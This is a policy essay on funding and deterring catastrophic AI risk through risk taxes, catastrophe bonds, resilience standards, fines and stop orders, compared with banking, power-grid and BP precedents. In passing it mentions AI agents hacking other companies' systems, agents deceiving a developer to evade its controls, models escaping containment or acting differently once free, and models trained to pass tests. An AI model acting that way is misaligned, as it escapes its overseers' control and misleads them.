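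Making rivals share the cost of a disaster need not make the developer that caused it less careful. In the simplest version, rivals pay only after the developer has spent everything it has. Friedman worries that bankruptcy could pass its models and staff to a less responsible owner, so he considers making rivals pay earlier, perhaps as a loan to the developer. Earlier payment could weaken the developer's incentive to take care, but he argues that rivals who expected it to be more reckless would also watch it more closely.

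The whole industry could still be unable to pay. A disaster large enough to ruin one AI company would probably reduce the value of the others just when they had to pay. The scheme also depends on reforms to liability law, because the other companies would owe nothing unless a court first held the responsible developer liable.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bringing in outside investors through the kind of bond that already covers hurricanes and earthquakes. Suppose investors put $100 million into a company that exists only to hold the money in safe assets, and the developer pays them $12 million a year. They get their $100 million back when the bond expires unless the event named in the contract occurs, in which case some or all of it goes towards the damage. The investors can't default, as a bidder in the 5 per cent auction might,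 because they have already handed over the money.

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year on average. They would want another four to six times that amount for taking on such an uncertain risk, so the developer would have to pay 10 to 14 per cent a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on the bonds, they would get $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. The article suggests that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even that would cover at most 0.5 per cent of a $1 trillion loss.

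The price of the bonds might be more useful than the cover, because it would show the public what investors think of the risk. A single price would be hard to interpret, though. A payment of 12 per cent could mean that investors expect to lose 2 per cent a year and want another 10 on top, or that they expect to lose 4 per cent and want another 8. Comparing developers would be more informative. If two bonds covered the same event and one had to pay 14 per cent while the other paid 10, investors would probably consider the first developer more dangerous.

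The article argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they could not understand the contract, or because they already owned AI shares that would crash on the same day. The article suggests investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

On top of the price set by investors, each developer would pay a surcharge based on an index of its safety practices, which independent assessors would compile. The index is meant to work like a credit rating, and it could fail in the same way. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave many bad securities excellent ratings.

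Investors and victims may also disagree about whether the named event has happened. If the bond pays only when a court awards damages, victims could wait years. A measurable event would be quicker, but it might not match the harm. For example, a bond might pay if an AI system gained control of more than a certain amount of computing power without permission. It would then pay if a system took over a data centre and did no damage, but not if a system caused a blackout from a single computer. The article suggests setting the money aside as soon as the measurable event occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability. A third possibility is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but each developer's own safety then has less effect on whether its bond pays.

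A bond that paid out only when losses exceeded a developer's resources could help a government set the risk tax. Its price would roughly indicate how likely investors thought such a loss was. The government would still have to estimate how large the loss might be, and add an amount for the risk of extinction, which investors would also ignore.

### A plain tax on computing power or revenue

Governments could avoid estimating the risk by taxing something easier to measure, such as a developer's computing power or revenue. Current American proposals mostly aim to share the profits of AI or pay for its side effects. Faivre and Cen describe Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time tax, paid in shares of large AI companies, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Virginia lawmakers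 have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use.

A tax of this kind would do little to make a developer safer. If a 1 per cent tax on revenue cost the firm in the example $200 million a year, it would cost the same with or without the safeguard. The other charges would give the firm very different incentives.

| Charge | Who sets the price | What the firm saves in charges each year by buying the safeguard |
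|---|---|---|
| Risk tax | The government, from the lowest bid | $475 million if the bid is accurate |
| Government insurance fee | The government, from a survey of experts | Up to $475 million, but nothing if the fee depends only on computing power |
| Shared residual liability | A formula divides the bill after a disaster | Nothing directly, though its rivals could save up to $475 million |
| Catastrophe bond costing $10 million a year | Investors and safety assessors | About $5 million if the price halves with the risk |
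| Tax on computing power or revenue | Legislators | Nothing |

In every case, the firm would also save $25 million a year in expected liability. Only an accurate risk tax, or an insurance fee that took account of the safeguard, would by itself make the firm spend $200 million on it.

A tax on computing power would discourage developers from training larger models, which would reduce the danger if larger models are riskier. But it would make safety research more expensive, since researchers need computing power to test models. Faivre and Cen warn that developers could move their computing to countries with lower taxes.

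A plain tax has practical advantages. Companies already know how to file tax returns, and tax authorities know how to audit them. Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen would use some of the revenue to pay for oversight of AI. That could include the experts and tests a government would need to charge developers according to their actual risk.

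## The case for resilience standards: requiring firms to withstand failure

A company can pay a risk tax without changing how it operates. The firm in the running example could pay $950 million every year, never buy the safeguard, and still cause the disaster. A resilience standard removes that option because an inspector can check, before anything goes wrong, whether the firm could withstand or contain a failure.

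Rules set in advance matter most for harm that nobody can undo. Compensation can pay for a shopkeeper's smashed window, but if thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model, no court award will bring back every copy. GovTech's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* describes an expert report for California that urged governments to act early on AI because some of the harm could be irreversible.

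But a regulator who sets a standard has to know which precautions work. Bank and electricity regulators have long experience of this problem.

### Banks: enough capital to survive a recession

Banks borrow most of the money they lend. Regulators make them raise the rest from shareholders, and this funding is called capital. The bank never has to repay it, so when loans go bad, the shareholders lose money first. Depositors and other lenders lose money only once the capital has run out.

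Suppose two banks have each lent $100 billion to businesses, and a recession wipes out $8 billion of the loans.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Owed to depositors and other lenders | $95 billion | $88 billion |
| Capital before the recession | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| Capital after the recession | None, and $3 billion short | $4 billion |

An $8 billion loss causes Bank A to fail, and somebody other than its shareholders must bear $3 billion of it. Bank B survives the same loss, and because its shareholders bear all of it, they have more reason than Bank A's to object to reckless lending. The requirement therefore makes a bank less judgment-proof as well as more resilient.

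Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets, weighted for risk. Most business loans count in full, many mortgages count for half, and US government bonds count for nothing. International rules set a minimum of 4.5 per cent for the most reliable kind of capital. American regulators add a buffer of at least 2.5 per cent for large banks, and a surcharge for the eight whose failure would do the most damage. Under the requirements that took effect in October 2025, JPMorgan Chase needed 11.5 per cent, made up of the 4.5 per cent minimum, a 2.5 per cent buffer and a 4.5 per cent surcharge. Wells Fargo's surcharge was 1.5 per cent.

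The US Federal Reserve designed the surcharge so that the expected damage from a giant bank's failure would be no greater than from an ordinary large bank's failure. If the giant bank's failure would do five times as much damage, the bank needs enough extra capital to make failure a fifth as likely. By the same reasoning, a developer whose worst accident could kill a million people should meet a much stricter standard than one whose worst accident could kill a hundred.

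Every year the Federal Reserve also tests whether large banks could get through a hypothetical recession. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10 per cent and house prices fell by a third. The Federal Reserve estimated that the 22 banks in the test would lose more than $550 billion, and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 13.4 per cent to a low of 11.6 per cent. A bank that does worse in the test has to hold a larger capital buffer. The Federal Reserve estimates the losses with its own models, so the result does not depend on a bank's opinion of its own safety.

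Economists disagree about how far capital prevents failures. Allen Berger and Christa Bouwman found in 2013 that American banks with more capital were more likely to survive banking crises, and that the same was true of small banks in normal times. But Òscar Jordà and colleagues, using bank balance sheets from 17 countries going back to 1870, found in 2021 that countries with better-capitalised banks did not have fewer banking crises, though they recovered from them faster. Capital may therefore do more to limit the damage from a crisis than to prevent one, which would be little help if the first failure were itself the catastrophe.

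A bank can also meet the requirement and still collapse. Silicon Valley Bank had a capital ratio of about 12 per cent at the end of 2022. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bonds it planned to hold to maturity by about $15 billion, nearly as much as its total capital. The rules allowed it to leave this loss out of the ratio. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and the bank failed. It was not yet subject to the annual stress test, and the 2022 test would not have exposed the problem anyway, because its severe scenario assumed falling interest rates.

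### Electricity: the 2003 blackout and the Texas freeze

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. The local utility's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise that other lines were overloading. Within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint task force of the two governments found that the utility had broken several of the industry's voluntary rules for preventing such blackouts.

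Congress made reliability standards for the electric grid mandatory in 2005, and the first took effect in 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes them. Engineers from the industry draft each standard, and companies vote on it before NERC's board adopts it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve the result, send it back, or order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. Six regional organisations audit the companies, visiting the most important grid operators about every three years, and violators can face fines.

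One central rule requires operators to run the grid so that it could lose any single line, generator or transformer without the failure spreading. Engineers call this N-1, because a system of N parts must keep working with one missing. The operator must show that the rest of the grid could cope if a particular line failed, so it does not have to estimate the chance of that failure. In the two decades after the 2003 blackout, the United States had no cascading blackout on that scale, though better equipment may be part of the reason.

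The mandatory standards did not require power station owners to protect their equipment against the cold. After a freeze disabled stations across Texas in February 2011, as another had in 1989, FERC and NERC staff recommended this protection, but it remained voluntary.

In February 2021 a longer and colder storm hit the state. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the grid came within minutes of a total collapse that might have taken weeks to repair. The state counted 246 deaths. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited loss estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion.

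FERC and NERC investigated power station failures in Texas and neighbouring states. They attributed 44 per cent to frozen equipment and 31 per cent to fuel problems, mainly with natural gas. Of the failures due to freezing, 81 per cent happened at temperatures within the plant's stated design limit. Owners' claims about what their plants could withstand were evidently less reliable than tests would have been.

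Owners of Texas power plants had a financial reason to prepare for a severe freeze. The state let the wholesale price of electricity rise to $9,000 a megawatt-hour during a shortage, hundreds of times its usual level, so a 500-megawatt plant that kept running could earn $4.5 million an hour. But an owner who expected such a freeze once in a decade could easily put the work off. If most owners had prepared, there would also have been no shortage to raise the price. And a well-protected plant could still run out of gas if the wells that supplied it froze.

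Texas began requiring winter protection later in 2021, and NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. Texas got through a severe freeze in December 2022 without ordering blackouts, while utilities in the south-east had to cut customers off. That freeze was shorter than the one in 2021, so the result is only weak evidence that the Texas requirement worked. The evidence against the voluntary approach is stronger, because owners had ten years before the 2021 freeze to act on the 2011 advice.

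### What a standard for AI developers would demand

A comparable standard for frontier developers would name the failures they must withstand and have outsiders test whether they could.

A resilience standard for theft might require a developer to keep its model weights safe from a team of ten skilled hackers with several months and $1 million to spend. This is roughly the third of five levels of attacker that the research institute RAND described in 2024. Inspectors could test this by hiring such a team to steal a decoy file. RAND thought no developer could yet keep out the most capable governments, so a standard that required this immediately would amount to a ban.

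An N-1 rule would require a model's containment during testing to hold even if any single safeguard failed. Inspectors might switch off a network filter and check that the model still could not reach the internet. Developers cannot yet contain their models reliably. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems.

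A developer would also have to show that it could withdraw a model quickly, which it could not do if it had published the model's weights. Withdrawal could also be difficult once hospitals and banks relied on the model, so the developer might need to keep an older one ready and practise switching customers over. The largest banks already have to write plans for their own orderly closure.

Incident response is easier to test. Inspectors could stage a simulated escape without warning and time how long the staff took to notice it and shut the system down. They could also check whether anyone on duty had the authority to shut it down.

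Financial reserves would do less for AI than capital does for banks because, like catastrophe bonds, they would cover only a tiny part of the worst losses. They might be more useful for paying a failing developer's security staff until somebody responsible took over its models. This would partly address Friedman's worry that bankruptcy could pass those models to a less responsible owner.

### The duties now in law

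The laws that now apply to frontier developers mostly require them to have a plan. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines this as the risk of certain incidents, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage.

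The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing a model. It must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and normally sends the state a summary about internal use every three months.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Surprisingly, the theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count on either ground. It might still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke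 it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) copies most of California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. It also requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the amended act does not include that bar.

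Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in the other two states. Each developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

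Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that these laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer is based, and that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. But Congress could still override them. A draft federal bill in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

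The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries such risk. Developers of these models must evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter. Developers may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then satisfy the European Commission in some other way. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026.

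The code comes closer than the state laws to requiring an outside test. Signatories must normally use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Their security must be good enough to stop at least criminals and disloyal employees. They must report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. If a model's risks are unacceptable, they must reduce them before going ahead, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

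| | California, New York and Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Publish and follow own plan | Stop at least criminals and insiders |
| Containment of models in internal use | Publish and follow own plan | Assess and reduce the risk under own framework |
| Withdrawal of a model | No specific duty | Required if necessary to keep risk acceptable |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
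| Outside check | Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Financial reserves | None | None |

### Following one's own plan

Requiring developers to follow their own plans can penalize those that set ambitious goals. Suppose one developer promises to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence services but manages to stop only criminal gangs. Another promises only to review its security once a year, and does. The first could be fined for breaking its plan, while the second has complied even though its weights may be much easier to steal. Lawyers for both companies will probably advise them to promise less in the next year's plan.

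The Illinois audit does not solve this problem. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report carried by Fox 32 Chicago, the auditor will review whether developers comply with their own policies. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass the audit by following that plan.

Evidence from banking suggests that companies may understate their risks when they help to set their own test. Since the mid-2000s, regulators have let many large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that loans German banks assessed this way defaulted more often than the models had predicted. The banks had charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

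Requiring developers to publish and follow a plan is still worthwhile. It stops them from quietly dropping precautions they have advertised, and lets insurers and customers compare developers' promises. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The published plans and incident reports could also help a regulator write an outside test later.

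### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies promised to control dangerous capabilities and to prevent their models from hacking into systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator would each check that the controls worked and report to a committee of the company's board.

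As written, these promises deal with containment more directly than the state laws do, and the companies need not wait until 2028 to hire auditors. But nobody can enforce the promises in court. Each company designs its own controls, and one that abandoned the accord would risk only embarrassment. The accord is therefore no stronger than the advice Texas power companies received in 2011. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

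The accord acknowledges that its steps might later become law, and it might influence negligence cases before then. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts can demand more care than an industry customarily takes. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat without a working radio fell short of reasonable care, although most tugs had none. The victim of an AI accident could cite the accord as evidence that reasonable developers hire outside auditors.

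### Objections to standards

Industry groups object that officials and auditors cannot judge a technology that its own makers barely understand. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill both "overly prescriptive" and "untethered to measurable standards", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. These complaints are in tension, but the second has some merit. TechNet, another industry group, warned that the Illinois law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to decide whether the results show that a model is safe enough.

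A standard can avoid part of this problem by specifying the result and leaving the method to the company. The N-1 rule, for example, does not tell a grid operator which equipment to buy. Regulators can also have the industry draft the rules, as NERC does, and keep the power to reject them. But this can be slow. Mandatory cold-weather standards took effect twelve years after the 2011 freeze. An AI regulator should therefore be able to write a standard itself if the industry delays.

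A standard that specifies a result works only if someone can test for that result. Inspectors can test whether hackers can steal a decoy file, or whether a model can escape containment when a filter is disabled. They have no comparably reliable test of whether a very capable model will behave well after release, because it might behave differently when it has more freedom. Standards are therefore better suited to preventing theft and escape than to preventing a loss of control after release.

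Rules also go out of date. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, arguing that small models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted. A limit based on computing power may miss such models and cover too many others. Mondaq cites a projection that the number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

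The laws allow for this to some extent. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, though it can only recommend changes. The New York State Senate text sets up an office to administer the law and make rules, inside the department that already supervises the state's banks and insurers. The Federal Reserve can also change the hypothetical recession in its bank stress tests every year without a new law.

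The most worrying objection is that compliance becomes mere paperwork. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, which found that officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A developer could fill its framework with procedures and never ask whether its containment would hold. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document how they dealt with specific dangers and why they accepted certain risks. They point to aviation, where detailed records of how engineers wrote and checked software let outside inspectors trace mistakes.

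Better records would help, but Texas's power plants had stated temperature limits and froze anyway. Firms would find it harder to pass unannounced drills and simulated thefts with paperwork alone. But companies will press for more predictable tests. American banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 over the secrecy of its stress tests, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and consult the public on its scenarios. Publication would let outsiders find errors, but a bank that knew the models could choose assets that did well in the test without being safer. An AI developer could similarly train its model to pass a published test.

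## The case for penalties: fines and orders to stop

A developer has little reason to pass a safety test if failing carries no penalty. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule before anyone has been hurt, whereas a court awards damages only after an injury. The fine goes to the state rather than to a victim. Courts can award punitive damages beyond the victim's loss, but only to an injured plaintiff.

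Like a risk tax, a fine can influence even a company that could never pay for the disaster itself.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). To deter a company from breaking a rule, the fine multiplied by the probability of being caught must exceed what the company gains. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must be more than four times the gain.

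The firm in the example saves $200 million a year by leaving out the safeguard, but its expected liability is $25 million higher, so it gains $175 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, any fine above $700 million would make it buy the safeguard.

Becker would set the expected fine equal to the expected harm, so that companies break a rule only when obeying it would cost more than the harm it prevents. Leaving out the safeguard adds $500 million a year of expected harm, so the fine would be $2 billion.

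The firm would buy the safeguard under either fine, but the two formulas can give different results. Suppose the safeguard cost $600 million a year and still prevented only $500 million of harm. Under the $2 billion fine, the firm could leave it out and risk paying, which is the efficient outcome. A fine high enough to remove the firm's gain would force it to buy a safeguard that cost more than the harm it prevented. But the second fine is much easier to calculate, because the regulator needs to know only what a precaution costs and how often it catches offenders, not the probability of a catastrophe, provided it is confident that the rule is worth obeying.

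Becker also pointed out that a government can save money on inspectors by raising the fine. A $50 billion fine with a 1-in-100 chance of detection has the same expected value as a $2 billion fine with a 1-in-4 chance. But the firm owns only $50 billion, so a higher fine could not make up for any further drop in the chance of detection.

A fine that is too small may be worse than none. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which some Israeli day-care centres began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and the parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. Companies differ from parents, but an AI developer could easily treat a small fine the same way.

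### Deepwater Horizon

The 2010 BP oil spill shows what happens when a government imposes very large penalties on a company that can pay them. BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon rig to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. By April the well was about six weeks late and $58 million over budget. On 20 April, BP sent home a crew that had come to test the cement sealing the well. The test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to half a day, though experts disagree about whether it would have revealed the fault. That night gas burst through the seal and exploded, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

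American law capped BP's liability for economic losses and damage to natural resources at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs. But the cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety regulation. BP, under intense political pressure, told the court in October 2010 that it would not rely on the cap. A federal judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014, so the cap would not have protected it anyway. Congress never abolished the cap, which has risen only with inflation, to about $168 million.

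After a meeting with President Obama in June 2010, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund, although no law required it to. BP suspended its dividend to help pay for the fund. The fund's administrator paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses before a court-supervised settlement replaced his scheme in 2012.

The fines came on top of this compensation. The Clean Water Act lets the government fine a polluter up to $1,100 per barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the polluter was grossly negligent. Government scientists had estimated that 4.9 million barrels escaped from the well. The court put the figure at 4 million and subtracted the oil BP had collected, which left 3.19 million. At the higher rate, the maximum fine was about $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion, or roughly $1,700 a barrel, payable over 15 years.

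BP also pleaded guilty to 14 criminal charges, including 11 of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress by understating how fast the oil was flowing. It agreed to pay $4 billion, most of which went to environmental restoration. The Securities and Exchange Commission collected another $525 million because BP had misled investors about the flow.

| What the spill cost BP | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clean Water Act fines | $5.5 billion |
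| Criminal fines and other payments under the plea | $4.0 billion |
| Penalty for misleading investors | $0.5 billion |
| Clean-up, compensation, restoration and other costs | about $55 billion |
| Total by early 2018, before tax | about $65 billion |

Penalties made up only about 15 per cent of what the spill cost BP, and liability and the clean-up were nearly all the rest. BP survived because it was worth about $180 billion before the spill, but the $50 billion firm in the example would have gone bankrupt.

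In hindsight, BP had an enormous incentive to be careful. The cement test would have cost roughly $600,000, including half a day's use of the rig. It would have been worth doing if it reduced the chance of a $65 billion loss by even 1 in 100,000. But BP had little reason to expect a bill of that size. The worst previous American spill, from the *Exxon Valdez*, would have brought a fine of only about $1.1 billion at the highest rate. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the company paid a criminal fine of just $50 million, about one day's profit. It was still on probation for that crime when the rig exploded. A penalty can deter only if the people making decisions expect it, so a government that wants to deter AI developers should announce large fines in advance instead of setting them after a disaster.

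The government tightened offshore drilling rules after the spill. It stopped new deepwater drilling for almost five months and broke up the agency that had both collected royalties from oil companies and policed their safety. It required companies to adopt formal safety management systems, get independent engineers to check their blowout preventers, and show that they could contain a runaway well. Four of BP's competitors promised $1 billion for equipment to cap such a well. The Trump administration relaxed some of the rules in 2019, and the Biden administration restored part of them in 2023.

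American waters have had no comparable spill since, but such spills were already so rare that this is weak evidence of better safety. Nobody can separate the effect of the penalties from that of the new rules. Regulators probably did more than the penalties to get well-capping equipment in place, because they would not issue permits without it.

### The fines in AI laws

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

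These limits are hard to judge without knowing the developers' revenues. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and other press reports that month put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. At its reported rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If those rates held for a full year, the EU maximum would rise to about $1.95 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI.

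Suppose a developer saves $100 million by skipping a safeguard that the law requires. By Becker's rule, the fine outweighs the saving only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than $100 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Impossible for a single violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Impossible for a single violation |
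| EU AI Act, turnover of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | About 5 per cent |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | About 8 per cent |

California would have to prove more than 100 separate violations before the fines outweighed the saving, even if it were certain to catch the developer. Under Illinois's SB 315, a fine would likewise have to exceed $100 million, however good the state's auditors were.

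The state fines may still matter indirectly. A finding that a developer broke a safety law would help victims prove negligence later, and could embarrass the developer in front of customers and investors. A $1 million fine may also be enough to make a developer file a report on time, because filing costs little, but it is far too small to influence decisions about security or computing power that are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

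The EU's fines are large enough to affect those decisions if the Commission is willing to impose fines near the maximum. The maximum also rises as a developer grows. But it is less than €100 million for a company with a turnover below about €3.3 billion, so a small developer with a dangerous model would have much less to fear.

No regulator had announced a fine under any of these laws by the beginning of December 2026. New York's act does not take effect until January, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August. California has had longer to act. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation, and the state has announced no penalty.

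A federal law could increase fines by counting each day of a breach separately. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would do this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for ordinary breaches. A developer that skipped the safeguard for a year could therefore owe $365 million, and a chance of detection of about 27 per cent would be enough to outweigh the $100 million.

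### Ordering a developer to stop

An order to stop using a model is usually a stronger sanction than a fine. If Anthropic had to withdraw all its models, it would lose roughly $180 million of revenue a day, or $8 billion in 45 days. An order would probably cover only one or two models, and many customers would switch to an older one. But even a tenth of the $8 billion would be 800 times California's maximum fine.

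An order to stop also removes the danger instead of putting a price on it. It works even on a company that can't pay a fine, and it can prevent a disaster that would leave nobody alive to collect one. But wrongly stopping a company does more harm than wrongly fining it, because it also hurts the hospitals and businesses that use its model.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine one that refuses. The United States has no law written for this purpose, but its government has used export controls instead. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes how they forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

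The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, its release or its use inside the company, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Much like California's SB 53, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or cyberweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

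The process has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days, based on a preliminary view of the evidence. In an emergency, the Secretary can do this without warning the developer. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the government must justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. A developer can generally go to court only after the final order, although it can challenge the law's constitutionality sooner.

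To make an order harder to evade, the bill also applies it to modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order says otherwise. Anyone who breaks an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day.

That fine alone would not be enough. A developer whose main models brought in $180 million a day could defy the order, pay $10 million a day and still keep most of that revenue. The stronger threats are that a court must order the developer to comply once the government proves a violation, and that anyone who wilfully breaks the order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

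### Anthropic's alternative

In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would use the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

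The main difference is that the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself, but would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, but "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) relates the draft to a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

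Requiring a judge's approval would help protect developers from a government that used safety as a pretext. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same administration could shut down a model for 45 days before any court reviewed the evidence. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so requiring their approval need not cause a dangerous delay. But the government would have to convince a judge who probably knew little about AI, using evidence that came largely from the developer.

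Both bills would also stop federal officials other than the Commerce Secretary from halting a model, even if the Secretary declined to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, even the President could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure. Anthropic's draft reportedly bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model, so it might rule out the kind of halt that the government had imposed on Anthropic four months earlier.

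### Waiting until the danger is imminent

Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act think the government would act too late under it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. For example, an evaluator might find that a developer could not reliably contain its next model. The government could fine the developer for breaking a rule, but it might not be able to stop the training unless someone could show that a disaster was close.

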